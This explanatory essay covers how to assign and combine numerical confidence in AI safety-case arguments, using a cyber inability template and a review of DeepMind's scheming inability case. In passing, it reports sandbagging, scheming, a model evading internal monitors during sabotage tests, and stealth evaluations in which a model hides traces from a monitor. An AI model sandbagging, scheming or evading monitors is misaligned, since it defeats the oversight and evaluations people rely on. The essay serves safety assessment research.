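# Graded credence for safety-case arguments in debates about AI risk

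## What is a safety-case argument, and what does grading it mean?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore platforms, usually before a decision about whether the system may operate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Developers had previously assured safety by following fixed design rules, and critics objected that these rules did not push them to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise, and those reasons hold only for the conditions of use that the document specifies.

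Researchers have more recently tried to write safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the method is awkward to transfer from aviation because aircraft engineers specify how a component should behave and then check that it does, while AI developers train a model and find out afterwards what it can do. Much of the evidence in an AI safety case therefore comes from tests, whose results can mislead. Grading an argument means giving its parts and its conclusion a degree of support between complete rejection and complete acceptance.

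### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, gives a detailed example of such an argument. It sets out how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add much to the risk of cyberattack. The top claim is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. In a complete safety case, this one would sit beneath a broader claim about every kind of risk, alongside claims about biological weapons, loss of control and so on.

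Two sub-claims support the top claim. The first is that the system, even with its safeguards removed, would not in any realistic setting uplift attackers who use conventional methods. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. "Uplift" here means helping a person perform like a more skilled class of attacker, for instance helping a technical non-expert perform like a cybersecurity apprentice.

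The step from the two sub-claims to the top claim also requires that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack. This is a side-claim, a stated condition that must hold for a step of the argument to be sound. Here it is true by definition, because "novel" means "not conventional". Other side-claims in the template are much harder to establish. For example, the developer has to list risk models, each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target, and then claim that the list is adequate. Governments do not always disclose how attacks happened, so an outsider's list may have gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby call their method for building and checking safety cases Assurance 2.0. Their paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) points out that a side-claim is logically just another sub-claim. "If the side-claim holds, the sub-claims imply the parent" is equivalent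 to "the side-claim and the sub-claims together imply the parent". A doubtful side-claim therefore threatens the conclusion in the same way as a doubtful sub-claim.

The evidence for the conventional branch comes from proxy tasks, which evaluators can run and which should track the dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver hunts for a string hidden in a target system, with one set for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. The branch rests on the result that the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this a claim about something measured. The developer needs a claim about something useful, namely that the model cannot help a non-expert attack real infrastructure. To support that claim, the developer must also argue that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the evaluators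 tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability, and that the model did not deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging).

A developer can't test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the branch on novel attacks relies on different evidence. The developer shows that it monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case when one appears, and has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues record the objection, or defeater, that novel attacks could do harm before the people monitoring can notice and respond.

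Even before we consider the defeater, the evidence doesn't support the sub-claim. The sub-claim is that no risk exists, but the evidence shows at most that the developer would catch the problem in time. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, filled in this branch of the same template with hypothetical figures. They claim that the developer detects a new type of attack and takes the model offline within seven days, and that an AI-enabled novel attack does no more than $1 billion of harm in that time. These claims can at least be checked, but they add a new side-claim that the activities between detection and shutdown follow one another without delay.

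### Three kinds of objection

Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by the part of the argument they challenge. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on, and a low score would then be poor evidence. An undercutting defeater challenges the step from evidence to claim. The scores may be accurate, yet adding them up across separate task sets could miss what a model can do when it combines its skills. Usage varies a little, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, apply "undercutting" both when the evidence is too thin and when there is a gap between the evidence and the claim.

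A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, and there is now such evidence against the inability claim for the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system during expert-led tests, and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. A model meets that threshold if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, confirms that it is the company's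 first model at this level. The 2024 template still illustrates how a safety case fits together, but it no longer describes the most capable systems.

A developer with a model like that has to argue in some other way. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
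- A control argument holds that the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause one but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- A deference argument holds that credible AI advisers, at least as reliable as human decision-makers, judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful, and OpenAI's grounds for releasing Astra fit that prediction. They include monitoring that can halt unauthorised activity, which is a form of control, and tests in which the model stayed within its permitted scope, which bear on trustworthiness. OpenAI itself published a defeater for the control argument, reporting that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain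 sabotage tasks.

### What the numbers could measure

Claims in the template are binary, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers might do better to attach probabilities to them. Developers would first need to specify which number they mean, because people conflate the probability of harm stated inside a claim, confidence that the claim is true, the weight of the evidence, and the strength of an argument in a debate.

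Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety objective under which risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A developer would then claim that the probability is lower. The one in ten million is a probability of harm and is part of the claim, whereas confidence, also called credence, is the assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. An assessor who has read the whole safety case might have 95% confidence in the claim, or only 60%. Doubt is one minus confidence.

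Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny. Past records show that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty, so, if the record is a fair guide, the forecaster can add that they are 95% confident in this one. The 95% is a claim about the reliability of the forecasting, separate from the claim about the weather. The analogy makes confidence in a safety case seem easier to estimate than it is, because a forecaster has many past forecasts to check and frontier AI developers have nothing comparable.

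Confusing the two numbers can make a system look far safer than the assessor believes it is. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the yearly probability of disaster is below one in ten million. The other 5% covers the possibility that the bound is wrong, and the claim puts no limit on how wrong. If the probability of disaster in that case were one in a thousand, the assessor's overall yearly probability would be roughly 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. That is 500 times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% case. A developer can also accept a looser bound in exchange for higher confidence, or the reverse. Barrett and colleagues note that a sweeping claim such as "no cyber risk" will probably earn less confidence than a modest one that harm above a stated size has at most a certain probability.

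Bloomfield and Rushby use the same distinction to separate internal from external assessment. In an internal assessment, the probability appears in a claim, for example that a system fails less than once in a million demands, and the argument has to justify it with evidence and reliability theory. They recommend this whenever someone needs an actual figure. An external assessment grades the argument from outside. They want one because logic alone doesn't capture degrees of confidence. If a sound case had less testing behind it, the reasoning would still hold, but readers should be less confident in the top claim. The assessor can give a single overall judgement or combine judgements about the parts. Bloomfield and Rushby use only elementary probability to combine them in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Either way, under Assurance 2.0 the assessor checks the logic first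 and assigns probabilities only if the case passes.

Barrett and colleagues also mention an indirect route, in which a developer complies with an engineering standard that defines the relevant probabilities, as DO-178C does for aircraft software. They found no equivalent for frontier AI. Goemans and colleagues deliberately kept numbers out of their top-level objective because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI. Grading the cyber template therefore has to mean external assessment.

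### Updating on evidence

Write P(C) for confidence in a claim C before seeing some evidence E, and P(C | E) for confidence after seeing it. The bar reads "given", and P(C | E) is a conditional probability: of all the situations in which E holds, the proportion in which C holds too. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

In this example with invented figures, an assessor starts out 50% confident that a model cannot help a non-expert find vulnerabilities. The model then scores below the threshold on the vulnerability-discovery tasks. A model that lacks the ability would score that low 95% of the time. The assessor estimates that a model that has the ability would do so 20% of the time, because the evaluators prompted it badly or because it was sandbagging. Out of 1,000 models, 475 of the 500 that lack the ability would score low, as would 100 of the 500 that have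 it. So 475 of the 575 low scorers lack the ability, and the assessor's confidence in the claim rises from 50% to about 83%.

If the assessor had started at 90%, the same test would have raised their confidence to about 98%. That figure is higher because the assessor was more confident before the test, not because the evidence was stronger. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby treat the weight of evidence separately from confidence. One measure they discuss goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking. It uses the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Here that ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, whatever the assessor's starting confidence. Another measure, due to Keynes, uses the ratio of confidence after the test to confidence before it, which is 1.65 for the assessor who began at 50% and 1.09 for the one who began at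 90%. Both measures take the logarithm of the ratio, so that irrelevant evidence scores zero. There is no single correct measure, and Bloomfield and Rushby see some value in asking assessors the different questions behind these measures and checking whether the answers agree.

The comparison with the opposite claim matters most when a test is easy to pass. If capable models also scored low 95% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the result would not be evidence for either claim. A second low score on the same tasks changes confidence very little, because it is expected after the first. A different kind of evidence, such as an experiment in which human novices use the model, can change confidence more because its outcome is harder to predict.

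In Assurance 2.0, the sub-claims and side-claim of a step must together guarantee the claim above. Debaters accept looser support, and an argument in a debate can be strong in the sense that it survives the objections raised against it. Methods for scoring networks of arguments assign a number to this kind of strength, but the number need not behave like a probability. The arguments for and against deployment can both be strong, whereas confidence in a claim and confidence in its negation must add up to one.

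Two claims are independent if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability that both are true is then the product of their probabilities. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that evaluators drew out the model's full ability and 90% confident that the model was not sandbagging. If the claims are independent, the assessor should be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, confident that both are true. If each claim is true exactly when the other is, that confidence should be 90%. The two claims are unlikely to be independent in the template, because Goemans and colleagues support both with evidence from fine-tuning, which is extra training meant to bring out hidden abilities. A single objection to fine-tuning can therefore weaken both claims.

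That is a small example of a shared premise, a claim that two or more supposedly separate arguments rest on. A calculation that treats such arguments as independent can count the same support or doubt twice. An argument can also be circular. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer supports an inability claim with an evaluation whose design already assumed that AI systems lack the ability.

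## Where do the starting probabilities come from?

To calculate confidence in a safety case, an assessor first has to put a probability on each of the lowest claims, the ones that rest directly on evidence. Sometimes this is easy. One of the lowest claims in the cyber template is that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability tasks. Anyone with the results can check that, and Barrett and colleagues would set its probability to 1. Their expanded version of the template also contains a claim that is harder to assess, that the developer will take the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. The assessor has to forecast whether executives would follow an emergency protocol that costs them money.

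### From a low score to a missing ability

Bloomfield and Rushby use software testing to illustrate the gap between a claim about something measured and a claim about something useful. The measured claim is that the tests reached a specified level of coverage of the code. The useful claim is that the software has no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging routines that a fault could switch back on. They treat the measured claim as certain once the evidence is in, since it only states what the evidence is. The doubt goes into the next step:

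confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the side-claim

In their example the side-claim is that the engineers measured coverage on the code that actually runs, and not on the source code.

The same formula works for an AI evaluation. In the earlier invented example, a low score on the vulnerability tasks raised an assessor's confidence from 50% to 83% that the model lacked the ability. Suppose the assessor is also 90% confident in the side-claim that the evaluators tested the same version of the model that the developer will release. Confidence in the useful claim is then 0.83 × 0.9, or about 75%. The assessor has to count each doubt only once. The 83% already allowed for poor prompting and sandbagging, the reasons a capable model might score low, so adding a side-claim that the model was not sandbagging would subtract for that doubt again.

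### Weighing the evidence

In Bayes' rule, P(C | E) is called the posterior and P(C) the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby use the posterior as their measure of confidence, but only after the assessor has checked the weight of the evidence separately. For this check they recommend confirmation measures, which include the two ratios described earlier, Keynes's and Good's, and a simple difference due to Eells. Writing ¬C for "C is false", the formulas are:

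- Keynes: log [P(C | E) / P(C)]
- Eells: P(C | E) − P(C)
- Good: log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

The table applies them to invented figures, with logarithms to base 10. The claim is that a model lacks some dangerous ability, and the evidence is a low test score. A model that has the ability would still score low 85% of the time on the weak test, but only 5% of the time on the strong test. A model without the ability scores low 95% of the time on both.

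| Test and assessor | Prior | Posterior | Keynes | Eells | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test, assessor nearly convinced | 95% | 95.5% | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Strong test, assessor undecided | 50% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.28 |
| Strong test, assessor nearly convinced | 95% | 99.7% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.28 |

The first two assessors finish at almost the same confidence. A decision-maker who saw only the posteriors would think the two safety cases equally well tested, although the weak test added half a percentage point and the strong one added 45. The bottom row shows why one measure isn't enough. Keynes's and Eells's measures both give the strong test a low score there, because an assessor who starts at 95% can gain at most five percentage points. Good's measure still gives the test a full score. The assessor's doubt fell from 5% to about 0.3%, which matters a great deal if the possible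 harm is severe.

A high prior can be justified, and aviation depends on one. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system runs for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Airliners need a critical failure rate of around one per billion hours, so testing alone would take about 115,000 years. But if engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, then after the same n hours they can expect roughly another 10n without a critical failure. That confidence needs a basis, such as formal proofs that the software meets its specification. Frontier AI developers have much less such knowledge about their models. If a developer's high posterior comes mostly from its prior, the reasons for the prior belong in the safety case, where critics can challenge them.

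We can also use the measures to catch inconsistent estimates, since each can be written using only the prior and the posterior. For Good's measure, the ratio inside the logarithm equals the odds on the claim after the evidence divided by the odds before it. Suppose an assessor reports that a low score moved them from 60% to 95%. Their odds went from 1.5 to 19, so they must think the score is nearly 13 times as likely from a model without the ability as from a model with it. If they also believe that a capable model would score low 20% of the time, they have made a mistake, because the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.2, or 5. The low score could justify a posterior of at most 88%.

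Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much weight is enough, presumably because the answer depends on how dangerous the system is. They also found that it gives no procedure for producing the probabilities that go into the formulas, so experts have to supply them.

### Weighing Google DeepMind's inability case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One branch of the argument is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use. The other branch, based on test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

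Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their external review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Two of them assessed the test evidence by asking, for each claim, whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison in Good's measure. They answered on a five-point scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

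For both stealth and situational awareness, the reviewers found moderate confirmation that the model did badly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the ability that would matter in deployment. They found moderate confirmation that the stealth tasks reflect the skill a real schemer would need, and only weak confirmation that a model which fails the situational awareness tasks lacks basic awareness. Most of the doubt is therefore about whether poor test results show that the model lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

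The reviewers relied mostly on two of the five stealth tests. In one, the model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, alter or delete the traces and complete the cover-up. In the other, it has to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor misses it. A very stealthy model should do well at both. A third test involves long-term strategic rule-breaking, but a stealthy model could fail it through poor planning. The reviewers thought the remaining two provided little information about stealth in particular, and elsewhere in the review they count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

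The situational-awareness suite has eleven tests, but nine are variations on one problem, in which the model must realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimate that there are about three distinct tests. Suppose that a model without awareness is twice as likely to fail a test as a model with it, and that the assessor starts with 50% confidence that the model lacks awareness. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by 2¹¹, or 2,048, and raise that confidence to 99.95%, while three would multiply the odds by 8 and raise it to 89%.

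Sandbagging is a more serious problem, because extra tests may not reduce it at all. Suppose a model with the ability has a 20% chance of deliberately failing every test in the suite. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the model lacks the ability can't get above 83%, however many tests the evaluators add. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging, but the reviewers found no argument in the safety case for ruling it out.

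The reviewers also attacked the branch stating that a model would need both abilities. Their main counter-example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, with no stealth involved. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 after a bad software deployment. This example is weaker because the loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, whereas its argument concerns deliberate scheming. But the safety case relies on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage is evidence against that claim regardless of intent.

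The review produced no starting probabilities. The reviewers chose not to publish point estimates because the inputs were highly subjective, the evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The two who did the weighing valued the exercise for making them look at the evidence from several angles, but reported that its outputs were "not directly useful". Bloomfield co-invented Assurance 2.0, so this verdict doesn't come from people hostile to the method. The reviewers did set a demanding standard by judging the case as support for a deployment decision, while conceding that DeepMind may have meant it only as exploratory research.

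### Fifty simulated experts

The Delphi method is a standard way to get a numerical estimate from a group of experts. Over several rounds, each expert gives an estimate, sees a summary of everyone's answers and revises. In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and shared 40 roles among them, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances that changed their answers less between rounds.

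Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The model's training data ended in October 2023, and all the questions appeared after 1 December that year. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The comparison should have favoured the humans, because their forecasts came from just before each question closed, sometimes with more than six months of extra information.

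Calibration is a limited test, though. If 40 of the 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives us no information about which 40. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those from Metaculus. Before crediting the panel with skill, we would also need evidence that it gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to the ones that didn't.

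Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to be sustained. They ran the whole procedure ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation across runs.

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
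| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators may bias the choice of tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Limited visibility of enhancements to the model | 62% ± 7 |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

Barrett and colleagues see the small standard deviations as a benefit, since critics of numerical confidence often complain that human assessors disagree. But these figures only measure how consistently the same model answers the same question. If GPT-4o-mini systematically underrates scheming, it will do so in all ten runs. The weighting has the same problem, since it gives more weight to instances that stick to their answers, whether or not those answers are right. Some evidence does link agreement within the panel to accuracy. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to disagree more when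 its forecasts were wrong, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

The 50 panellists are also instances that share one set of training data and one set of weights, so we should expect their errors to be highly correlated. If the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, averaging n panellists removes as much random error as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With 50 panellists and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent experts.

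It is also unclear what the percentages are probabilities of. Unlike a Metaculus question, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no deadline and no rule for deciding the answer. Read literally, it is almost certainly true, since it only says that something may happen. It would be more useful to ask whether the objection defeats a particular developer's safety case, but the template doesn't describe a particular developer or model. So even if the panel forecasts well on Metaculus, we would need a further argument that it can judge objections. The same step, from what was measured to what is useful, caused the trouble in DeepMind's case.

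### What newer forecasting evidence adds

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger one might do better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) summarises tests of models between 2023 and 2025. Single models that could not look anything up performed near chance. On 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, the leading models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than they would have by quoting the base rate. Larger models and extra training narrowed but did not close the gap with superforecasters, the best human forecasters.

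*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports Brier scores for part of that gap. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. On one benchmark, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. Models of the GPT-4 Turbo generation scored about 0.122 when given the human crowd's forecast on market questions, and 0.136 without it. These models are old now, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models forecast.

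The evidence is mixed on whether a panel of different models would solve the independence problem. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites an earlier result in which the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a human crowd's. It also cites later work finding that forecasts from frontier models can be highly correlated, so the most accurate individual models do not necessarily make the best panel.

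A test on the 2026 football World Cup supports the same conclusion. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had models from four companies research and forecast all 104 matches. All four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because most matches have an obvious favourite. But I'd expect a safety assessor to notice how much the explanations differed, with one model citing the market in 12% of its forecasts and another in all of them. Varied written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a panel's judgements are independent. The same caution applies when a language model scores its own arguments.

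### Asking human experts

Human experts share blind spots too, but there are established procedures for getting estimates from them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified Delphi process called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts make private estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. Working alone first makes it harder for one confident person to anchor the group. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend the same order for reviewing safety cases.

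Murray and colleagues model whole attack scenarios, so their questions differ from those in the GPT-4o-mini experiment. They ask for quantities such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the chance that a given step succeeds. They also tie some estimates to evidence, for example by asking how the chance of success would change if a model reached a certain benchmark score. These estimates are easier to challenge than a bare "68%", because a critic can dispute the link between the score and the chance of success.

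Each expert gives a most likely value and an interval around it. A computer then draws many random samples from the experts' distributions, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and combines them into a distribution for the overall risk. The result therefore reflects disagreement between experts. By contrast, the ± figures in the GPT-4o-mini table show how much the panel's average varied between runs and don't measure disagreement among the panellists.

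Disagreement between experts can change the estimate itself as well as its uncertainty. Suppose a conclusion requires two independent claims to be true, and one expert gives each claim 95% while another gives each 55%. If we average the experts first, each claim gets 75% and the conclusion gets 56%. If we first calculate the conclusion's probability for each expert, we get 90% and 30%, which average to 60%. If a safety case reports only the averages, readers can't tell which method was used or that one expert thinks the conclusion is probably false.

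Human estimates are also hard to check. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, and that few people are expert in both AI and a given area of risk. They therefore explore using language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. This comparison can show that a model agrees with the experts, but if the experts are wrong, a model that makes the same mistakes will score better than one that doesn't.

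People who work on safety cases are mostly sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view and one a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the qualitative evidence that an argument rests on to a single number. The supporter had used Bayesian networks, which represent how claims depend on one another, and found that experts could give useful estimates of both the starting probabilities and how the evidence should change them.

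## How does confidence pass from sub-claims to the claim above them?

Once an assessor has put a probability on each of the lowest claims, they work up through the safety case to the top claim. At each step, they combine their confidence in a group of sub-claims into a single confidence in the claim above. Assurance 2.0 requires the sub-claims and side-claim of a step to guarantee the claim above them, so the natural starting point is the probability that the sub-claims and side-claim are all true.

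### The product rule and the sum of doubts

For any two claims A and B, the chain rule of probability gives:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If A and B are independent, P(B | A) is just P(B). For a step with a side-claim W and sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ, all independent, this becomes the product rule:

confidence in the claim = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

Assessors can seldom show that claims are independent. The sum of doubts gives them a cautious figure that doesn't need the assumption. The step fails if at least one of its sub-claims or its side-claim is false, and the chance of that can't be more than all the separate doubts added together:

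doubt in the claim ≤ doubt in W + doubt in S₁ + … + doubt in Sₙ

Adding up the doubts about each sub-claim can overstate the doubt that all of them are true, because it counts a case more than once when several are false in it. Suppose confidence in each of two sub-claims is 90%. Confidence that both are true is then 81% if they are independent and 90% if they are always false together. If they are never false together, the sum is exact, and the two 10% doubts leave 80% confidence that both are true.

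The 80% and 90% are Fréchet bounds, the lowest and highest probability a combination of claims can have when nobody knows how the claims depend on each other. For claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the bounds are:

max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all are true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ)

The lower bound is the sum of doubts written as a confidence, with negative results rounded up to zero. Another pair of bounds applies when several sub-claims offer alternative support and one would be enough:

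max(c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ P(at least one is true) ≤ min(1, c₁ + … + cₙ)

Barrett and colleagues write that independent doubts add up exactly, but exact addition requires that no two of the claims can be false together. For two independent claims with doubts d₁ and d₂, the combined doubt is d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂, which is the product rule in another form. Adding the doubts therefore overstates the combined doubt by d₁d₂. This is one percentage point when confidence in each claim is 90%, but at 50% the product rule gives 25% confidence that both claims are true, while adding the doubts gives zero.

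### Seven days to take a model offline

The expanded cyber template includes the claim that a developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues support it with three sub-claims: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days of detection, and the model goes offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false. To illustrate the rules, they assign made-up confidences to each sub-claim given its evidence and to the side-claim attached to that evidence.

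| Sub-claim | Given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Remove | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying the last column gives 21.8% confidence that all three sub-claims are true. The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence. This means the three confidences are compatible with at least one stage always failing, not that the claim is false. The upper bound is 48%, the confidence in detection. The step also has a side-claim that no delay occurs between the stages. With 80% confidence in that side-claim, the product falls to 17%.

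Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%. The fragment's seven components are three judgements about evidence, three side-claims about that evidence and the side-claim about delay. If all seven have the same confidence p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p must be 99.27%. Under the sum of doubts, the 5% doubt is split equally among the seven, so p must be 99.29%.

This is a demanding requirement for a claim about whether executives will follow an emergency protocol, and that claim is only a small part of the case. A case with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each to reach 95% for the top claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that even 95% may be too low when the possible harm is severe.

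Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both rules for Assurance 2.0 and no longer recommend them for general use. The calculated confidence falls at every level, so the top claim always gets a very low figure. The result also hardly depends on the shape of the argument. In the cyber fragment, the product rule gives 17% whether the assessor arranges the seven components in three branches or in one list. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the problem to the different purposes of logic and probability. In logic, every sub-claim must be true, whatever the reason for having several. But sub-claims might cover different hazards or check the same thing in different ways, and in the second case an extra sub-claim should raise confidence.

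### Choosing a formula by how the sub-claims relate

Bloomfield and Rushby published a replacement in December 2025 and posted a revised version in March 2026. They treat doubt about a claim as a set of concerns, each a scenario in which the claim would be false. Every sub-claim eliminates some of these concerns. Confidence in the claim depends on how much of the doubt the sub-claims eliminate together, and the formula for calculating it depends on how their contributions overlap.

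- Diverse sub-claims tackle the same concerns by different methods. If the methods fail independently, the assessor multiplies the doubts. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that software has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. The remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.
- Partitioned sub-claims each deal with a separate part of the concerns, such as one hazard or one component. The assessor takes an average of the confidences, weighted by how much of the total concern each part represents.
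- A contained sub-claim eliminates only concerns that another sub-claim eliminates anyway, so it adds nothing. The claim gets the highest confidence of any single sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby see little practical use for such arguments, but the formula gives a cautious figure for diverse evidence when nobody can justify independence.
- Cumulative sub-claims build on one another, and the claim needs all of them. The assessor uses the chain rule, multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim given that the earlier ones hold.

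Bloomfield and Rushby apply these formulas and the two older rules to a step whose three sub-claims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.255 + 0.16 | 0.865 |
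| Contained | highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Diverse | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 |

In the cumulative row, 0.89 is the confidence in the second sub-claim given the first, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third given the first two. In the partitioned rows, each figure is the confidence in a sub-claim for the part of the concerns it covers.

Doubt about the claim ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, mostly because of the choice of formula. To reach 99.7% confidence in the claim with the product rule, an assessor would need 99.9% confidence in every sub-claim. Very few tests could raise confidence that much, but an assessor can get the same effect by deciding that the sub-claims are diverse. Critics therefore have as much reason to examine that decision as the test results.

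The upper Fréchet bound on the probability that all three sub-claims are true is 0.80 with these confidences, so the table's rows from 0.85 upwards must measure something else. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. Their logical check still requires every sub-claim to be true, but they calculate confidence from the union of the concerns that the sub-claims eliminate. This makes sense for diverse evidence, because a flaw in the static analysis doesn't cancel what the testing showed.

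Even so, multiplying doubts can overstate the support from diverse evidence. Each confidence is a posterior, so it includes whatever the assessor believed beforehand. If two worthless tests each leave an assessor at 50%, where they started, multiplying the two doubts gives 25%. Confidence then appears to rise to 75%, although neither test provided any evidence.

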